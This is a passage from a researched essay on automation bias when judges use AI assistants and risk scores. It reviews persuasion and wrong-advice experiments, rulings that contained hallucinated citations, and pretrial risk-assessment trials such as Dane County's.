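Suppose the judge checks the draft line by line. The payment dates and the quotation from the lease are accurate, but the draft doesn't mention the emails. To find them, the judge would have to search the file, which would use up much of the time the assistant saved. A promise that a human will check the output is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) quotes the technology chief of the American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes, on the humans who work with its new AI arbitrator: "their role is to review and validate the AI's output". A reviewer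 with that job is much more likely to catch a false statement than an omission.

Knowing that the system is fallible also helps less with a generated summary than with a score, which a judge can give less weight. A judge who learns that summaries leave things out doesn't know whether this one has omitted something that helps the landlord or the tenant, so it isn't obvious which way to correct, and the only real remedy is to go back to the file.

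### The argument and its source

Judges might still hope they would read a memo more sceptically if they knew an AI had written it. Aydin and Malle tested a version of this idea on members of the public in *Dissociated Responses to AI* (2024). They suspected that people respond separately to the content of advice and to whoever gives it.

In their first experiment, 196 people recruited online read about a parole request and an insanity plea. The researchers chose these cases because people in a pretest were split almost evenly on them. Participants rated their support for one decision, such as granting parole, from 0 to 100. They then read an argument for or against it and rated their support again. Half of them read that the argument came from a "legal advisor" and half that it came from an "AI legal advisor", with no other difference between the two versions.

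| Case | Shift after an argument in favour | Shift after an argument against | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | +5.1 | −8.9 | 14.0 |
| Insanity plea | +8.8 | −7.3 | 16.1 |

Participants were randomly assigned an argument to read, and any change caused by answering twice should be the same in both groups, so the difference between the groups measures the arguments' effect.

The label made no detectable difference to the size of the shift. In the parole case, the results were about four times as likely if the AI and human advisers were equally persuasive as if they were not. In the insanity case, they were only about twice as likely, which is weak evidence. Participants did think less of the AI, giving it an average approval rating of 49 out of 100 in the insanity case, compared with 59 for the human. The gap in the parole case was similar (54 and 62) but could be due to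 chance.

People in the first experiment heard from only one type of adviser, so they never had to choose between a human and an AI. In the second experiment, 211 new participants each read one case and heard opposing arguments, one from a human and one from an AI. The arguments again shifted people's views in both directions, and whether they came from the human or the AI again made no detectable difference. Participants trusted the AI slightly less than the human on competence (3.14 versus 3.47 on a scale from 0 to 5) and much less on moral qualities such as integrity (2.54 versus 3.48). But how much a participant trusted an adviser was almost unrelated to how far that adviser's argument had shifted their views.

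If judges react the same way, a judge could sincerely say "I don't trust AI" and still be moved by an AI's memo as much as by a law clerk's. A good argument is equally good whoever wrote it, so this isn't a fault in itself. But the 14-point gap in the parole case should worry a court, because it arose between people who had read the same facts and differed only in which argument they were given. The opposing lawyer normally supplies the other argument, but can't answer a memo that only the judge has seen.

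This finding may not apply to judges. Aydin and Malle chose arguments that were well made and about equally strong, and they note that a weak argument might harm an AI more than it would a human. The participants were lay observers with nothing at stake, and the cases were chosen to be finely balanced. The arguments might barely sway a judge with a settled view of parole law.

### Volume and accuracy

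An assistant can also produce many more arguments than Aydin and Malle's advisers did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 members of the public. In the experiments on opinions, participants gave a score out of 100 for how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then scored their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

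The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Ordinary online workers raised it by 4.7 points. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. A separate experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion by letting participants donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

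The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Under that limit, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together. But when the researchers analysed claims and words together, the number of claims was more closely tied to persuasion than the number of words.

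Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People whose partner had made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had "lied or made things up" (correlation 0.05).

A judge reading a memo is in a very different position from these participants. The researchers told the AI to persuade, and it argued for one side only and could answer objections as they came up, whereas a bench memo is supposed to cover both sides and can't reply. The participants were paid to chat about policy, while a judge has legal training, must give reasons, and hears from opposing parties eager to point out mistakes. Knowledge of the issue reduced the AI's advantage over human persuaders only slightly, from 7.0 points among less informed participants to 5.4 among better informed ones. This is weak evidence about judges, though, because knowing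 about a policy is not the same as being trained to weigh evidence.

The persuasive effect of making more claims is the finding most likely to carry over to judges. If it does, a memo could sway a judge while sounding neutral, for instance by making twelve points for the landlord and four for the tenant. All twelve might be accurate, and the imbalance might only reflect how much each side had filed. Nobody seems to have tested this on judges. The finding about false claims may carry over too, at least when the judge doesn't look anything up, because a false statement in a well-organised memo looks the same as a true one.

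In these experiments, the AI's effect on participants' opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That does little to protect court decisions, because judges can act while the effect is still strong. If a judge signs an eviction order the same afternoon they read a persuasive memo, the order stays in force after the memo's influence has faded.

### When one side has the better advocate

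An AI assistant that reads the parties' filings could also be swayed by them and pass that influence on to the judge. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how strongly AI models respond to good advocacy. This is the experiment behind Suttle's remark that research assistants shape human judges' decisions.

They took 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups, two of which had also written arguments, then acted as judge. Each read the facts and one argument for each party, and named a winner. The researchers assigned the advocates to the sides at random, so no advocate had the better cases overall. A judge model that ignored the quality of the advocacy should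 therefore have sided with each advocate about half the time. For any pair of advocates, the measure of persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the number of cases each advocate won and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100 and the other wins 25, p is 50/200, or 0.25, which is the winner's margin above an even split.

Stronger advocates did better in all 20 set-ups. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time.

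A better advocate may win by raising a point the other side missed, which also helps the judge, or by presenting the same points more convincingly, which helps only the client. To separate these, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write a second set of arguments after reading a summary of what the lawyers in the real case had argued. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have helped them catch up. For most of the judge models, the stronger advocates' average margin changed little, so missed points are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

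In the eviction case, suppose the landlord has an experienced lawyer and the tenant has none. A judge who reads both sides' filings knows which one a professional wrote and can make some allowance for that. But if the landlord's more persuasive brief leads the assistant to write a memo in the landlord's favor, the memo presents the lawyer's advantage to the judge as apparently neutral analysis. A judge who reads both the brief and the memo may then count the landlord's argument twice, treating the memo as independent confirmation.

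That route to a human judge is a hypothesis, because the models in the experiment named winners and did not write memos. The cases were also deliberately hard, with no agreed answer, and a model might be much harder to sway in an ordinary rent dispute. Human judges respond to good lawyers too, and Suttle points out that nobody knows whether they do so more or less than the models. If judges are more easily swayed than the models, an assistant's memo could reduce the advantage of having the better lawyer. A low score for persuadability isn't necessarily reassuring, since a model that cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one would also score low.

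### Rulings that contained AI errors

The AI errors discovered in court are mostly false citations and quotations, because an opposing lawyer can look those up. An order that overlooks two emails is much harder to spot, because judges don't have to mention every document and an appeal court may be unable to tell whether the judge weighed the emails or never saw them. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often generated text changes decisions, but they do show how false statements get past a judge.

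One of the two American orders withdrawn in 2025 was an opinion in a securities case, issued on 30 June by the New Jersey chambers of Julien Neals. According to the ABA Journal, Neals withdrew it on 23 July, after a lawyer pointed out misstated case outcomes and fake quotations in a letter. Neals (2025) explained to the courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. Chambers policy prohibited this, but staff had only been told about the policy orally. Somebody then posted an early draft before the usual citation checks. If this account is right, the judge can't have over-trusted the AI, because he didn't know that anyone had used it. The case shows poor supervision of staff and a failure to check. The intern may have shown automation bias, but Neals's letter doesn't describe what the intern believed.

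On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate's chambers in Mississippi posted a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. Bloomberg Law reported that the order referred to parties, allegations and quotations unconnected to the case. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* also lists misquoted state law among the errors in the two judges' orders. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the case docket, and that chambers had posted an early draft by mistake. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight". Chambers plainly failed to check the draft, and some weakness in supervision contributed. Neither judge said in his letter whether he had read the draft before it went out.

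Wingate also said that the mistakes did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. He was assessing his own order, but if he is right, the AI changed what the order contained without changing who won. His staff now print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. This should catch an invented precedent, but it would not reveal the tenant's missing emails.

An Indian case comes closer to automation bias by a judge. In August 2025, a trial judge in Andhra Pradesh rejected objections to a court-appointed commissioner's survey in a land dispute, citing four precedents that did not exist, according to Pandit and Zaffar. (The High Court's judgment, as published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, gives the number as five.) When the High Court demanded an explanation, the judge reported using an AI tool for the first time and citing the cases in good faith. Readwhere's *HC warns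 judges against use of AI in judgements* adds that the judge had believed the cases were genuine. If so, this was an error of commission. The judge also failed to check the cases, and automation bias is the better description only because of the judge's stated belief in the output. The judge had an obvious interest in presenting the mistake as innocent.

Even here, there is no evidence that the AI changed the outcome. The judge may have reached the decision first and then asked the tool for authorities to support it. The High Court let the order stand because it held that fake citations don't invalidate a ruling whose legal principles are otherwise correct, as Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound* reports. When the case reached India's Supreme Court in February 2026, the justices called reliance on invented precedents "misconduct",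 but their order in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Another Versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Another* (2026) shows that they were concerned with the process of adjudication, not the result.

Review by a second court doesn't reliably catch these errors. In July 2026, India's Supreme Court set aside an insolvency ruling by the National Company Law Tribunal. Mondaq's *AI And Legal Hallucinations* reports that the tribunal had apparently found its precedents through its own research with an AI tool, since neither party had submitted them, and that the appeal tribunal upheld the ruling without noticing the errors. Some of the cited judgments did not exist. Others did not support the point, according to Mondaq's *AI-Hallucinated Precedents And The Integrity Of Adjudication In India*, so confirming that each case existed would not have caught every error. The original tribunal's mistake could be automation bias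 or simple carelessness. The appeal tribunal may not have known that AI was involved, in which case it placed too much trust in the lower tribunal rather than in AI.

A similar case involved a customs official's penalty of 425 crore rupees (4.25 billion) against a diamond trader. The Gujarat High Court dismissed the trader's appeal in January 2026. ETV Bharat's *SC Quashes Rs 425 Cr Customs Penalty, Slams AI-Generated Precedents* (2026) reports that the trader's side then argued in the Supreme Court that AI had generated several of the legal authorities the official cited, and that the justices looked them up one by one and quashed the penalty in September.

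## Experiments in which the system's advice is wrong

The judge in Andhra Pradesh accepted invented precedents from an AI tool, but nobody knows how many other judges received similar output and caught the errors. To measure how often people follow wrong advice, researchers have to give them wrong advice in cases with a known right answer.

### What such a test needs

A direct test of automation bias has to include wrong advice, because checking the advice only makes a visible difference when it is wrong. If a system correctly recommends detaining a defendant and the judge follows the recommendation, the order is the same whether the judge checked the recommendation against the file or signed without looking.

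An experiment that gives judges wrong advice needs a comparison group without advice, because people make mistakes on their own. If 30% of judges would wrongly detain a defendant without advice, and 45% do so after a wrong recommendation, the advice accounts for only 15 of those 45 percentage points.

The right answer in a court case is often hard to establish, so some researchers write cases in which the evidence clearly points one way. Others use old cases in which police records show whether the defendant reoffended, but "wrong" has a looser meaning there. A tool that puts a defendant's risk of reoffending at 20% hasn't malfunctioned if he reoffends, because about one in five defendants with that score should. Someone who trusted the estimate predicted wrongly but couldn't have found the answer by checking, so the error isn't clearly automation bias.

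### A simulated criminal case

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran the closest simulation of a judicial task in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They modelled it on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials there see the rating first, then confirm or modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement suggests automation bias, although the officials might have reached most of the same ratings by themselves.

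In the first experiment, 150 members of the Spanish public each judged three criminal cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. Each case came with seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Participants did not know how accurate the system was.

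Half the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating off the screen. The other half gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or modified the rating. Everyone rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

| Share of participants who were correct | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, case with the wrong rating | 66.2% | 36.8% |
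| Own judgement, both cases with the right rating | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Confirming or modifying the wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Seeing a wrong rating before judging lowered the accuracy of people's own judgements by 29 percentage points. Judging first did little to reduce the rating's effect on their later decisions. Among those who judged first, 66.2% were correct before they saw the wrong rating and 43.2% afterwards, and the remaining gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

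Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong rating, and 10 of those 25 had judged first. Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 still gave the correct answer at the end, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". Wrong advice more often made people unsure than persuaded them. The effect in court would depend on the decision. Doubt about guilt should lead to an acquittal, so an innocent defendant might be safe from this kind of error, but a judge in a bail hearing who settles on "medium risk" might well require cash bail.

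Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger version with 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain. Each judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements, so that anyone who read the evidence could see the answer, and participants rated guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put guilt at 18.1 on average, and people who saw the rating first put it at 28.2. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, those who judged first averaged 79.8 and those who saw the rating first averaged 70.8. Seeing the wrong rating first shifted the averages by nine or ten points even in these easy cases, though they stayed on the correct side of the scale.

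Correct advice had no clear benefit in the second experiment, so the large gain in the first may not be reliable. Again, judging the cases before seeing the AI's ratings did not protect participants from its errors. When they later confirmed or modified the wrong ratings, only 31.3% of those who had judged first were correct in all three cases, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI first.

Neither experiment had a group that looked at the case twice without any advice. Some of the drop from 66.2% to 43.2% could therefore come from people reconsidering the case, or from being asked on screen to confirm a rating instead of giving their own. But the order effect in people's own judgements doesn't depend on that comparison. If a court required judges to record a view before opening the AI's output, their first view would probably be better, but the court would then need a way to stop the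 output from making it worse. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI only as a second opinion and having another person or a committee resolve any disagreement.

### Predicting who will reoffend

Bail decisions depend on predictions, and several experiments have asked lay people to make such predictions about real defendants. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), 103 Americans read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida. About three quarters of the participants reported having served on a jury. They predicted whether each defendant would commit a crime within two years, saw a computer program's prediction, and could then change their answer. They knew from the start that the program was correct for 68% of defendants.

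Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. This figure understates the advice's influence, because they already agreed with the program 71.7% of the time. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23%. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, which implies roughly 230 corrections and 160 new mistakes, since every change either corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the program every time.

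Advice that a defendant is dangerous may be at least as persuasive as advice that he is safe, judging by the counts in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study. They concluded that advice had more effect when it predicted no new crime, because 260 of the changes went in that direction and only 130 in the other. But participants expected new crimes far more often than the program did, so there were many more disagreements for its predictions of no new crime to resolve. Those predictions reduced the disagreements from 1,149 to 939, or by 18%. Where the program predicted a new crime and participants did not, its advice reduced the disagreements from 309 to 229, or by 26%.

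In follow-up studies, participants learned after every prediction whether the defendant had in fact reoffended. The feedback didn't make them rely on the program more, even when most of its early predictions were correct. Paying people for accurate predictions didn't change how they used the advice either, but paying them to follow it did. Each of these groups had only about 20 people, so the studies could have missed modest effects. The effect of paying people to follow the advice fits McLaughlin and Spiess's argument that people follow a recommendation more when they lose something by departing from it.

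Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found much stronger influence. They asked 554 American online workers to estimate, in steps of 10%, the chance that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Each worker assessed 25 defendants, and a random group also saw an estimate from a tool about as accurate as the PSA. Each estimate earned a score:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

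The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. Someone who puts the risk at 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant does neither and 0.51 if not. The average score was 0.756 without the tool and 0.786 with it, while the tool's own estimates scored 0.807. So people with advice improved about 59% as much as they would have by copying the tool's estimates.

Green and Chen's participants gave the tool an average weight of 0.61, while those of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed only 7.6% of their predictions. The kind of answer people could give helps explain the difference. A person who lowers an estimate from 80% to 60% has moved a long way, but would still answer "yes" to a yes/no question. Green and Chen's participants also saw the tool's estimate before committing to an answer, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told theirs that the program was often wrong. Experiments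 that vary only such a warning are better evidence of its effect.

The tool's influence varied by defendant. When its estimate was higher than the average estimate from people without advice, participants gave it a weight of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When its estimate was lower, the weights were almost identical. Participants also went above the tool's estimate more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%). Double counting seems to explain part of this. The tool had already used prior convictions, but participants raised their estimates again when they saw a long record, which was more common among the Black defendants. The resulting difference in predicted risk was small. The tool raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and when the results are averaged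 by defendant, that gap could be due to chance.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), who study how public officials use algorithmic advice, describe a related pattern they call "selective adherence," in which officials follow the advice when it fits a stereotype and discount it when it does not. This would be a particular problem in court because a judge who overrides some recommendations looks independent, and the pattern would only show up across many cases.

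Green and Chen also asked participants to rate the tool and their own performance. Participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw, and those who were more confident in their own predictions did worse. Yet they could tell roughly how much the tool had influenced them. This counts against the hope that awareness of influence will produce good judgement, because participants noticed the influence but could not tell whether the advice was accurate enough to justify it.

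A second experiment examined appropriate reliance more directly. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen had 1,156 people make similar pretrial predictions, with the tool's estimate presented in five different ways. None of the five presentations got people to rely more on better estimates. With three of them, including the one that simply displayed the number, people relied less on better estimates.

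In Green and Chen's experiment, people did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the tool's estimate and then predicted again. They got 60% of the available improvement, compared with 46% for people who saw the estimate straight away, and the racial gap in the tool's influence was much smaller. Agudo and colleagues found no such benefit in final decisions, but they looked separately at cases where the advice was wrong. Green and Chen averaged over good and bad advice from a tool that usually did better than the participants, so people could improve by moving towards its estimates. Participants who predicted first also made better initial predictions than people who never saw the tool, apparently because they learned from its earlier estimates. Predicting first may therefore make people better forecasters in general without making them better at catching a particular mistake.

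### Clinicians and child-welfare workers

All of these participants were lay people with little at stake. Medical studies test people closer to professional practice, on questions that often have a clearer right answer. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Only one drug on each patient's list was unsafe for that patient. In some cases the software correctly flagged the unsafe drug, in others it missed that drug and flagged a safe one instead, and in the rest it gave no alerts.

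| Share of cases in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

In this study, errors of commission rose by 56.9 percentage points, from 7.4% to 64.3%, which Agudo and colleagues incorrectly cite as a 56.9% increase in prescribing errors. Errors of omission rose by 28.7 points. The total number of prescribing errors, including slips unrelated to the alerts, was 86.6% higher with wrong alerts than with none.

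The students could have avoided these mistakes by checking the standard drug reference in the software. All of them had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check, so the experiment can't show whether this instruction helped, but it didn't prevent the problem.

The software may still be useful despite automation bias on this scale. Adding the two rows of the table gives about 57 errors per 100 cases without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with wrong ones. If students behaved as they did here, alerts would reduce these errors overall as long as the alerts were wrong in fewer than about a third of cases. This calculation treats every error as equally serious, which is doubtful in medicine and more so in court, where preventing errors in other cases does little for a person who is wrongly detained.

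Qualified clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In another study, radiologists misread mammograms after a supposed AI program suggested the wrong classification.

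The best evidence of professionals resisting bad advice comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child-abuse hotline workers there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the software miscalculate some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated them and compared the correct scores with the ones workers had seen.

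The workers paid attention to the tool. After the county introduced it, the investigation rate for families who should have been in the highest risk category rose from 58% to 71%. But they didn't rely on its score alone. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. The strongest evidence is that workers investigated families who belonged in the highest category at about the same rate whether the screen showed a high score or, by mistake, a much lower one.

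Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the screen wrongly put a family in the highest category, workers still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all families shown in that category. Declining to investigate these families required a supervisor's approval, which may have discouraged some overrides. An investigation also isn't necessarily a mistake because the score was too high.

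The workers may have achieved these results without noticing anything wrong with the scores, simply by acting on what the caller told them. Whether or not they noticed the errors, an independent source of information protected the families. The workers could also see the county's records, with the correct values of facts that the software had entered as zero, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after its introduction will do as well. Most of the scoring errors were small, so the study contains fewer tests of grossly wrong advice than it might seem.

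For professional judges, the nearest equivalent is Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of Maryland sentencing guidelines that people, rather than software, had miscalculated. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges in that study were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly low for a violent offence, and tended to discount one that was mistakenly high. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given judges or lawyers deliberately wrong AI advice and measured how often they followed it.

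Grgić-Hlača and colleagues justify using lay people by arguing that judges differ in their experience with such tools and in their courts' attitudes to bail. That isn't a strong reason, since researchers could randomly assign judges to receive advice or not, and the differences would tend to balance out. Nor can one assume that judges would be immune to the errors lay people make. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on sequences of decisions suggesting that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, treating a streak of one outcome in independent cases as if it made the other outcome more likely.

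### Which conditions resemble a courtroom

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias, though studies rarely isolate its effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Most of the nine tested either online workers with no stake in the task or experts on unfamiliar tasks, and where experts did their usual kind of work, the evidence of bias was much weaker. But the experts also had more reason to be careful than online workers paid to finish quickly, so their motivation may have mattered as much as their knowledge.

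*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. Cadets followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice. If judges are similar, a court that only counts how often they follow incorrect advice could miss the larger problem of judges rejecting correct advice.

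Experience probably helps judges most when the advice contradicts something in the file. A judge who has read hundreds of police affidavits may see at once that a "low risk" label doesn't fit the threats described in the affidavit. But experience did not weaken anchoring in Englich's studies.

The other information available to the decision maker may matter more. The Allegheny hotline workers heard the call and could consult the records, whereas lay people in the prediction experiments saw little beyond the facts the program had already used. A bail judge with a police affidavit and two lawyers in the room is closer to the hotline workers' position. Kentucky's bail judges, who decided over the phone, had less information, and a judge who reads only an AI summary has even less. Good information also helps only if people use it, as the medical students with their drug reference showed.

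De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice. Lyell and colleagues found no effect from interruptions or from longer, more complicated cases, but their complicated cases were not much harder than the simple ones, so this is weak evidence that workload doesn't matter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data were less likely to fix an AI's mistakes if a correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Kentucky similarly made overriding the system more work than agreeing with it, by requiring a reason only for overrides.

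Accountability could make judges either more or less likely to question a system's advice, depending on what they have to answer for. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people who must answer to others show less automation bias, and note that this is relevant to judges, who are publicly visible and sometimes elected. A judge who expects an appeal court to examine the reasons for an order has an incentive to check the advice behind it, but one who fears blame for overriding the advice has an incentive to follow it, much like the participants whom Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid to follow the program.

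The kind of mistake also matters. Before signing an order, a judge can check whether a precedent exists or a summary has left out an email, but nobody can check in advance whether a defendant will miss court. Researchers disagree about which kind of task is more prone to automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues associate it mainly with tasks that have a knowable answer, such as diagnosis, and associate algorithm aversion with forecasts. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* reports that most of the studies that found automation bias involved forecasts, and suggests that people rely on the system because forecasting is difficult. Judges often face both tasks at once. A bail judge may have to check whether the criminal record behind a defendant's score is his, and also decide how well the score predicts what he will do next.

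## What happened when courts gave judges risk scores

Most of what researchers know about how judges use risk scores comes from courts that introduced a tool and recorded the decisions that followed. Those judges had lawyers arguing in front of them and a defendant awaiting their decision, conditions that no online experiment can reproduce. But researchers did not control the tool's advice, and they often cannot tell whether a judge was right to follow it.

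### Dane County's bail hearings

The strongest evidence is still the Dane County trial, in which staff gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) printout only in even-numbered cases. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' interim data on 1,891 cases, the printout raised the judge's agreement with the PSA's recommendation from 69.9% to 75.5%. The lower figure is for cases in which the judge did not see the printout, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report it, rounded to 70%, as the rate at which judges followed the PSA when they had it.

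The judge required cash bail about equally often with the printout (25.6% of cases) and without it (25.2%). Anyone who looked only at those two figures would conclude that the printout had no influence. Splitting the cases by what the PSA recommended gives a different picture:

| PSA recommendation | Judge followed it, printout withheld | Judge followed it, printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% of 344 cases | 51.6% of 335 cases |
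| Signature bond | 85.1% of 599 cases | 88.6% of 613 cases |

The printout made the judge stricter with people for whom it recommended cash bail. It may also have made the judge more lenient with the others, though that difference is small and could be due to chance. The two shifts cancelled out overall. Imai and colleagues also saw hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky, but those groups were small.

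The Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing from the trial period in which a recommendation may have changed the decision. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, including one for allegedly punching his fiancée during a fight, and had missed a court date. The court commissioner, Brian Asmus, called it a close call, said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" and ordered a signature bond. He might have done so anyway, but a recommendation is most likely to affect the result when the decision is close.

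Commissioners like Asmus are judicial officers who handle first appearances, and the published analyses call them judges. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025), only one commissioner took part in the study that produced the interim data. We can therefore learn a good deal about one person from those 1,891 cases, but much less about judges in general.

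The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, found larger shifts at high scores. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, like the 22-year-old in the earlier example, 58% received a signature bond when the commissioner had no PSA and 45% when the commissioner had one. An increase in cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. The PSA made no significant difference to new crimes (28% with it, 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

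Griffin and colleagues add that in the cases with a PSA, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had access to it too. This complicates all these figures, because a prosecutor who saw "5 out of 6" may have asked for cash bail, and the commissioner may have been responding to that request. A commissioner who understood automation bias could discount the PSA and still be influenced by it through the prosecutor's request.

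The study offers two tentative explanations for why outcomes stayed the same. The PSA seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Bail also seems to have had little effect on behaviour. The study estimates that only about 5% of arrested people would act differently depending on which bail order they received. If so, crime would barely have changed even if commissioners had followed the PSA in every case, so a flat crime rate is poor evidence about how much the PSA influenced them.

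### Errors that the court cannot see

Determining whether the PSA made bail decisions more accurate requires counting mistakes. The court can count the signature bonds that ended in a missed court date or a new crime, but because of the selective labels problem, it can't tell how many people who had to post cash bail would have attended court and committed no new crime without it.

One way to estimate how people who were denied release would have behaved is to assume they would have acted like released people with the same score. That ignores anything the judge noticed that wasn't in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, instead used the fact that some courts assign cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, so researchers can observe how such people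 behave. But this method provides no evidence about people whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

The Dane County trial randomly assigned which cases came with a printout, so researchers can measure how much the printout changed the judge's error rate, even though they can't learn the rate itself. Suppose that in each group of 100 cases, 70 people would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The court can't observe that number, but random assignment makes it roughly equal in the two groups. Without the printout, the judge releases 52 of the 70 on a signature bond, so 18 get unnecessary cash bail. With the printout, the judge releases 50, so 20 do. Researchers can count the 52 and the 50 because those people were released and stayed out of trouble. Unnecessary cash bail therefore rose by two, and the increase would be the same if the hidden total were 60 or 80.

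This reasoning assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the bail order. That is plausible but not certain, because the recommendation also covered supervision, which could change how people behave after release.

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, releases followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% of cases without the printout to 21.3% with it. Releases followed by no new crime rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about the same amount. By this rough calculation, the two kinds of error together fell by just under 2 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and a more refined method, found no significant change in errors for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

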